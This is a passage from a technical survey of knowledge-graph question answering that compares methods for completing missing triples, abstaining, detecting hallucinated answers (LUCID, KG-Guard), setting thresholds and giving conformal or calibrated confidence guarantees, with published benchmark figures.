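Kang and colleagues also built TGComplete, which takes candidate triples from retrieved text and rejects those it classifies as unsupported. With 40% of the needed triples deleted, 15.2% of the triples it added on ComplexWebQuestions and 21.4% on WebQSP matched a deleted one, compared with 2.6% and 13.5% for GoG. However, 24.4% of the triples it rejected on ComplexWebQuestions and 50.2% on WebQSP were correct. These rejection figures may use a looser test of correctness than the figures for added triples. If the tests were the same, a larger share of the rejected triples than of the added ones would be correct.

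The text also supported fewer of its triples than its design suggests. The same 7-billion-parameter model proposed and judged the triples, and an independent judge found that the text clearly supported only 16.8% of those the model had accepted on ComplexWebQuestions, compared with 2.3% for GoG.

### Abstaining

When TGComplete abstains from adding a triple, it still answers the question. On samples of 300 questions, its accuracy did not differ detectably from GoG's. The rejected triples seem to have mattered little, since adding all of them would have connected the question to the correct answer for only 2.7% of the questions TGComplete got wrong on ComplexWebQuestions and 5.3% on WebQSP.

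Even so, the answers themselves often lacked support. On ComplexWebQuestions, 30.5% of GoG's correct answers couldn't be reached through the graph even with all the added triples, so they must have come directly from the model. Two people checked a sample of answers from both systems and could verify only 5.0% of GoG's and 6.7% of TGComplete's. Rejecting a doubtful triple doesn't help a reader much if the model then answers from memory.

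Some of the evidence on whole questions comes from experiments described earlier. Canedo's strict instruction to use only the supplied facts nearly eliminated correct answers when the triples were irrelevant. This suggests that current models can abstain when told to, though F1 doesn't distinguish an abstention from a wrong answer. Xie and colleagues found that models abstained less often with text search. The same could happen with a graph, where a search for Bong's birthplace returns true but irrelevant triples about him.

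Under the usual scoring, which BRINK, MissDiag and *Explore-over-Graph* all use, an abstention gets the same zero as a wrong answer, so guessing can raise a system's score but never lower it. On the true-or-false questions about obscure entities, the graph agent ARK-V1, which often abstained, was only 6 points ahead of o1 without a graph in plain accuracy. Subtracting a point for each wrong answer widens the gap, with ARK-V1 scoring about 69 and o1 about 34.

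## Detecting hallucinated answers

A system can abstain sensibly only if it can identify which of its answers are likely to be wrong. A hallucination detector scores each answer after the model writes it. The system can then withhold the doubtful answers, send them to a stronger model or pass them to a person. Current detectors for graph answers remove many errors, but they also reject many good answers and can't determine whether a correct answer has support.

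### Signals a detector can use

Suppose a model answers "Japan" to the Parasite question. A detector could look for signs of trouble in four places.

The first sign of a hallucinated answer is the model's uncertainty, measured by the probability it assigned to the words of its answer. A low probability suggests a guess. But a model can assign a high probability to a wrong answer, and a low probability may only mean that the same answer could be worded differently, such as "South Korea" or "Republic of Korea".

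Agreement among repeated answers is another signal. SelfCheckGPT asks the same question several times and flags "Japan" as a possible hallucination if it appears in only a few of the answers. This multiplies the computation needed and misses any mistake that the model makes every time. In *When to Trust*, Ren, Li and colleagues (2026) propose Ca2KG, which needs only three answers. After the first, it tells the model to assume that answer was wrong, once because the evidence was poor and once because the model misused it. The confidence score is the share of the three answers that agree. The method addresses overconfidence in ordinary graph retrieval, where they found that models often report high confidence even when the retrieved triples are incomplete.

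A detector can also compare the answer with the retrieved text. If the triples put Daegu in South Korea, "Japan" contradicts them.

The last signal is the shape of the retrieved subgraph. Japan may be in the subgraph only because Hiroshima, Daegu's twin city, is in Japan. A detector can learn that when a question asks about a birthplace, a relation like "twin city" rarely connects the film to the correct answer.

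### LUCID: attention combined with the graph

Zhu and colleagues, who found the average hallucination rate of 29.65%, built a detector called LUCID that combines several of these signals.

1. While the model writes its answer, LUCID records how much attention each answer token gives to the words for every entity and relation in the prompt. For each attention head, an entity's score is the average

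$$s_e = \frac{1}{mk}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\sum_{j=1}^{k} w_{ij},$$

where the answer has $m$ tokens, the entity's name has $k$, and $w_{ij}$ is the attention that answer token $i$ gives to name token $j$. Relations get scores in the same way.

2. A small language model measures how similar each relation is to the question. "Place of birth" should score higher than "twin city".
3. A graph neural network takes these numbers as features of the entities and relations. In two rounds, it combines each entity's features with those of its neighbours and the relations between them. It then adds up the results for the whole subgraph and outputs a probability that the response contains a hallucination.
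4. LUCID flags the response if the probability is above a threshold.

Zhu and colleagues trained the network on Readi's responses to questions from ComplexWebQuestions. Readi drafts a path of relations and edits it when it doesn't fit the graph. They tested the network on responses from Readi, Think-on-Graph and StructGPT to questions from GrailQA, WebQSP and QALD-10. Two people labelled each response independently, and a third settled disagreements.

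The table shows the published results for LUCID and 4 of its 15 baselines, averaged over the nine combinations of system and question set. AUC is the chance that a detector gives a randomly chosen hallucinated response a higher score than a randomly chosen sound one, so guessing gets 0.5.

| Detector | Main signal | AUC | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | Uncertainty | 0.68 | 64% |
| SelfCheckGPT (NLI version) | Agreement among answers | 0.73 | 67% |
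| TruLens Groundedness | Consistency with retrieved text | 0.73 | 67% |
| ReDeEP (chunk version) | The model's internal signals | 0.75 | 69% |
| LUCID | Attention, relations and graph shape | 0.78 | 73% |

LUCID had the best overall score in all nine combinations, although some baselines beat it on single measures. Its lead is modest, and most of the baselines had no training on labelled graph answers. Accuracy alone is a poor guide here because only about 30% of responses were hallucinated. A program that flagged nothing would catch no errors but still be right about 70% of the time, only slightly less often than LUCID.

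LUCID depends most on attention. Its performance fell sharply when Zhu and colleagues replaced the attention scores with random numbers, and only moderately when they removed the relation similarities. Developers of closed models don't normally expose attention weights, so LUCID can't check those models' answers directly. Even with open models, Zhu and colleagues left out some responses because extracting their attention weights used too much memory.

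LUCID can also be used to choose which answers to send to a stronger model. In one test, Qwen2.5-7B answered every question, and the larger Qwen3-235B redid the ones that LUCID flagged. With Think-on-Graph on WebQSP, exact match rose from 67.3% to 73.2%, compared with 74.3% when the larger model answered everything. Combining the models gave about 85% of the improvement for 42% of the cost ($26.77 instead of $64.25). That is roughly twice the improvement expected from spending the same money on randomly chosen questions.

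### KG-Guard: a detector for closed models

*KG-Guard* (Sawczyn, Bielak and Kajdanowicz, 2026) detects hallucinations using only the question, the retrieved subgraph and the answer, so it also works with closed models. It checks each entity in the answer separately, so it can flag one wrong name in a list. It first marks the question's entities and the proposed answers in the subgraph, then adds a node that represents the question. A graph neural network processes the resulting graph, and a small classifier estimates the probability that each proposed answer is wrong.

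The F1 scores below measure how well each detector flags wrong entities in answers from Llama 4 Scout. PUGG is a set of Polish questions on Wikidata.

| Detector | WebQSP | ComplexWebQuestions | PUGG |
|---|---|---|---|
| KG-Guard | 82.0 | 87.4 | 84.3 |
| SelfCheckGPT, ten answers | 61.2 | 84.0 | 85.5 |
| GPT-5-mini as judge | 59.2 | 84.2 | 81.2 |
| Flag every answer | 65.9 | 83.5 | 83.5 |

On the last two sets, more than 71% of the proposed entities were wrong. Flagging every answer therefore gives an F1 of 83.5, so F1 understates KG-Guard's advantage on these sets. Averaged over all levels of recall, KG-Guard's precision on ComplexWebQuestions was 94.2%, compared with 71.7% for flagging every answer.

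On WebQSP, 85.3% of the entities GPT-5-mini flagged were wrong, but it caught only 45.3% of all the wrong ones. Which detector does better also depends on the system that produced the answers. With answers from another system, G-Retriever, GPT-5-mini beat KG-Guard on all three datasets (85.9 against 77.4 on WebQSP). A stronger judge from 2026 might beat KG-Guard more often. Sawczyn and colleagues also trained a separate KG-Guard for each combination of retriever, answering model and system, which adds work whenever an operator changes one of them.

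KG-Guard's training labels come from reference answers, so it has also learned the errors in those answers. If a reference list is incomplete, a correct entity missing from it is labelled "hallucinated". This matters most on WebQSP, where auditors judged only about half of the sampled question-answer pairs to be correct. When Sawczyn and colleagues showed Llama 4 Scout KG-Guard's flags and let it revise its answers, exact match on WebQSP rose from 42.8% to 60.4%, but some of that gain may come from KG-Guard having learned the annotators' habits.

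### When resemblance to the evidence misleads

A detector can work for one model and fail for another. *Evidence Graph Consistency in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Shen, 2026) describes a detector that uses passages of text as evidence instead of a knowledge graph. It builds a small graph for each answer by linking every sentence to the passages it resembles. Sentences without links should be a warning sign of hallucination.

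Shen tested this on 5,767 responses from six models. For the three Llama 2 models, sound answers had slightly better-connected graphs than hallucinated ones, as expected. For GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Mistral-7B, hallucinated answers had the slightly better-connected graphs. In one case, GPT-4 explained how to clean under a laptop keyboard in words close to those of the passages, but added a step that no passage supported. The answer got a perfect score because the invented step resembled the evidence.

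The mechanism is plausible, but the evidence for a split between model families is weak. Only 4.4% of GPT-4's responses were hallucinated, or about six in the test set. The pattern also depends on how similar a sentence and a passage must be before the program links them. Shen used a threshold of 0.4, but at 0.6 and above, sound answers had the higher scores for all six models. The overall signal was also weak, with an AUC of 0.56.

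Anyone using a detector should test it on the model it will check. A graph agent could produce similar errors, because an answer that uses the film's country of origin closely resembles the retrieved triples.

### What a detector buys

Suppose a system gives 1,000 answers, of which 300 are hallucinated. Its detector flags 80% of the hallucinated answers (its sensitivity) and accepts 80% of the sound ones (its specificity).

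| | Flagged | Accepted |
|---|---|---|
| 300 hallucinated answers | 240 | 60 |
| 700 sound answers | 140 | 560 |
| Total | 380 | 620 |

The system now returns 620 answers, of which 60 (9.7%) are wrong. The error rate has fallen by about two-thirds, but the system also withholds 140 correct answers. With sensitivity and specificity of 70%, which is closer to LUCID's results, it would return 580 answers, of which 15.5% would be wrong.

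In general, if a share $h$ of answers is hallucinated, the error rate among accepted answers is

$$\frac{h(1-\text{sensitivity})}{h(1-\text{sensitivity}) + (1-h)\,\text{specificity}}.$$

A detector's value therefore depends on how often the model it checks hallucinates. If only 50 of the 1,000 answers were hallucinated, the 80% detector would cut the error rate from 5% to 1.3%. However, it would flag 230 answers, 190 of them sound. Reviewers may stop paying attention if more than four in five flagged answers are sound.

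An operator can move the threshold to return more answers or to make fewer errors. These invented settings are roughly what one detector of this quality could achieve with 300 hallucinated answers in 1,000:

| Setting | Sensitivity | Specificity | Answers returned | Wrong among them | Sound answers lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 50% | 95% | 815 | 18.4% | 35 |
| Middle | 80% | 80% | 620 | 9.7% | 140 |
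| Strict | 95% | 50% | 365 | 4.1% | 350 |

LUCID sets its threshold where the product of sensitivity and specificity is highest. This treats the two as equally important, which suits a benchmark but not every use. A medical service might choose a stricter threshold and send the answers that fail it to a specialist, while a film quiz could use a more lenient one.

A system held to a very low error rate may have to leave most questions unanswered. *Meet, Compare, or Abstain* (2026) cites results from questions about images, where a system held to a 1% error rate could answer fewer than 7.5% of questions using the model's own confidence, and about 15.6% using a trained selector. The paper's own system, LatWeave, has no threshold for deciding when to answer. It answers from stored facts without a language model and abstains when a fact is missing.

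### Methods that come with a guarantee

A threshold for accepting answers may have worked on past answers partly by luck. *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (2026) accounts for this in question answering generally. For each threshold, it measures the error rate among accepted answers on a labelled calibration set and calculates an upper confidence bound on that rate. It then chooses the threshold that accepts the most answers while keeping the bound below a target.

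In the example above, 60 errors in 620 accepted answers is an observed error rate of 9.7%, with an upper bound of about 12% at 95% confidence. An operator who wanted to promise an error rate below 10% would therefore need a stricter threshold. The promise holds only if future questions resemble the calibration questions.

#### Conformal prediction on a graph

Conformal prediction returns a set of answers that is guaranteed to contain at least one correct answer with a chosen probability, $1-\alpha$. *Conformal Path Reasoning* (Lin, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) applies this method to paths in a knowledge graph.

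1. A program retrieves paths for each calibration question, and a small neural network scores them. Lower scores are better.
2. For each question, the program records the lowest score of any path that ends at a correct answer. If there is no such path, it records infinity.
3. It sorts the $n$ recorded scores and uses the one in position $\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha)\rceil$ as the threshold.
4. For a new question, it returns the entity at the end of every path that scores at or below the threshold.

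With 99 calibration questions and $\alpha = 0.3$, the threshold is the 70th lowest score. If the new question comes from the same source as the others, its score is equally likely to rank anywhere from 1st to 100th among all 100 scores. It therefore has at least a 70% chance of falling at or below the threshold, in which case the set contains a correct answer.

| Promised coverage | WebQSP: achieved | WebQSP: answers per question | ComplexWebQuestions: achieved | ComplexWebQuestions: answers per question |
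|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 76.8% | 17.8 | 76.6% | 24.0 |
| 50% | 61.4% | 7.1 | 58.8% | 11.4 |
| 20% | 50.8% | 1.6 | 29.9% | 3.4 |

The coverage guarantees held, but a list of 18 candidates with a 77% chance of including a correct answer isn't much use to someone who wants a single answer. Several systems without a guarantee put a correct answer first on 80% to 90% of WebQSP questions. The tests also stop at 70% coverage, perhaps because retrieval limits the coverage any threshold can achieve. If the program finds no correct path for more than 30% of questions, it can't reach 70% coverage even by returning everything it finds.

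The main assumption is that the calibration and new questions are exchangeable, meaning their order makes no statistical difference. If users start asking about a new subject, the guarantee no longer applies. The guarantee also holds only on average over all questions, so coverage can be much lower on hard ones. An answer counts as correct if it matches the reference, whatever path led to it, so the country-of-origin shortcut would satisfy the guarantee.

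UAG, an earlier method from *Towards Trustworthy Knowledge Graph Reasoning* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2024), sets conformal thresholds within the search itself. Lin and colleagues object that this makes the scores no longer exchangeable, because the entities available at the second hop depend on the first threshold, which depends on every calibration question. UAG also adjusts the error rates of its components to control the total error rate. Ni and colleagues report that UAG can meet any coverage target, but in the newer tests it missed every target of 50% or more on ComplexWebQuestions.

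*Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees* (2024) proposed a way to give such guarantees for longer, open-ended answers. *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Improving Factuality of Generations by Large Language Models* (2026) splits a response into claims and removes those whose uncertainty is above a calibrated threshold. The remaining text is probably factual, but a strict factuality target can leave very little of it.

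#### Confidence without a guarantee

A system can also report a confidence level and let the user decide. DoublyCal, from Lu, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Double-Calibration*, first estimates how reliable a path of relations is. During training, that reliability is the share of entities at the end of the path that are correct, adjusted for small numbers:

$$p^* = \frac{0.5 + \text{correct entities}}{1 + \text{all entities}}.$$

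For the question "What is the name of Snoopy's brother?", the relation "sibling" leads to Spike and Belle, which gives a confidence of 1.5/3 = 0.5. Requiring the sibling to be male leaves only Spike and raises the confidence to 1.5/2 = 0.75. A small model learns to predict these values for new questions, and the answering model receives the path with its predicted confidence.

With GPT-3.5 on WebQSP, the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy was 19.6 points using Reasoning on Graphs and 4.5 points using DoublyCal. On ComplexWebQuestions, the gap was 27.4 points using Reasoning on Graphs and 17.9 using DoublyCal, still too large for users to rely on the stated confidence.

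### Checking the derivation with a formal query

If the graph wrongly lists Daegu as a city in Japan, the answer "Japan" follows from the retrieved triples. The human annotators who labelled LUCID's test data could consult outside sources and mark the answer as false, but LUCID and KG-Guard receive no outside facts to check it against. They might still flag it if the subgraph happens to resemble others that led to errors.

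The detector accepts correct but unsupported answers for a different reason. KG-Guard's training labels mark "South Korea" as "factual" even if the model answered from memory or from the film's country of origin, so a detector that learned the labels perfectly would accept the answer in either case.

Running the question's formal query on only the retrieved triples directly tests whether they support the answer. This check needs no training data or threshold, and it gives the same result every time.

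| What the agent did | Detector using the graph and answer | Formal query on the retrieved triples |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieved the full path, answered "South Korea" | Should accept | Accepts |
| Retrieved the full path, answered "Japan" | Should flag | Rejects |
| Used the country-of-origin shortcut, answered "South Korea" | Should accept | Rejects |
| Retrieved a false triple about Daegu, answered "Japan" | Probably accepts | Accepts |
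| Used a different but valid path, answered "South Korea" | Should accept | Rejects |

The query catches the shortcut, but it also rejects sound reasoning that follows a different path, and it repeats errors in the graph. Its main weakness is that someone has to write it. Benchmarks often supply the query, but users ask questions in ordinary language that a model has to translate, and small models often write queries that return nothing. A query can also run without matching the question. A model that answers with the film's country of origin instead of the director's country of birth might make the same mistake in its query, and the check would then confirm the wrong answer.

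Even so, a person can read a three-line query and see that it never mentions the director, but could not learn this from a detector's score of 0.3. Neither Zhu and colleagues nor Sawczyn and colleagues compare their detectors with a manual check of the query, although WebQSP supplies a query for most of its questions.
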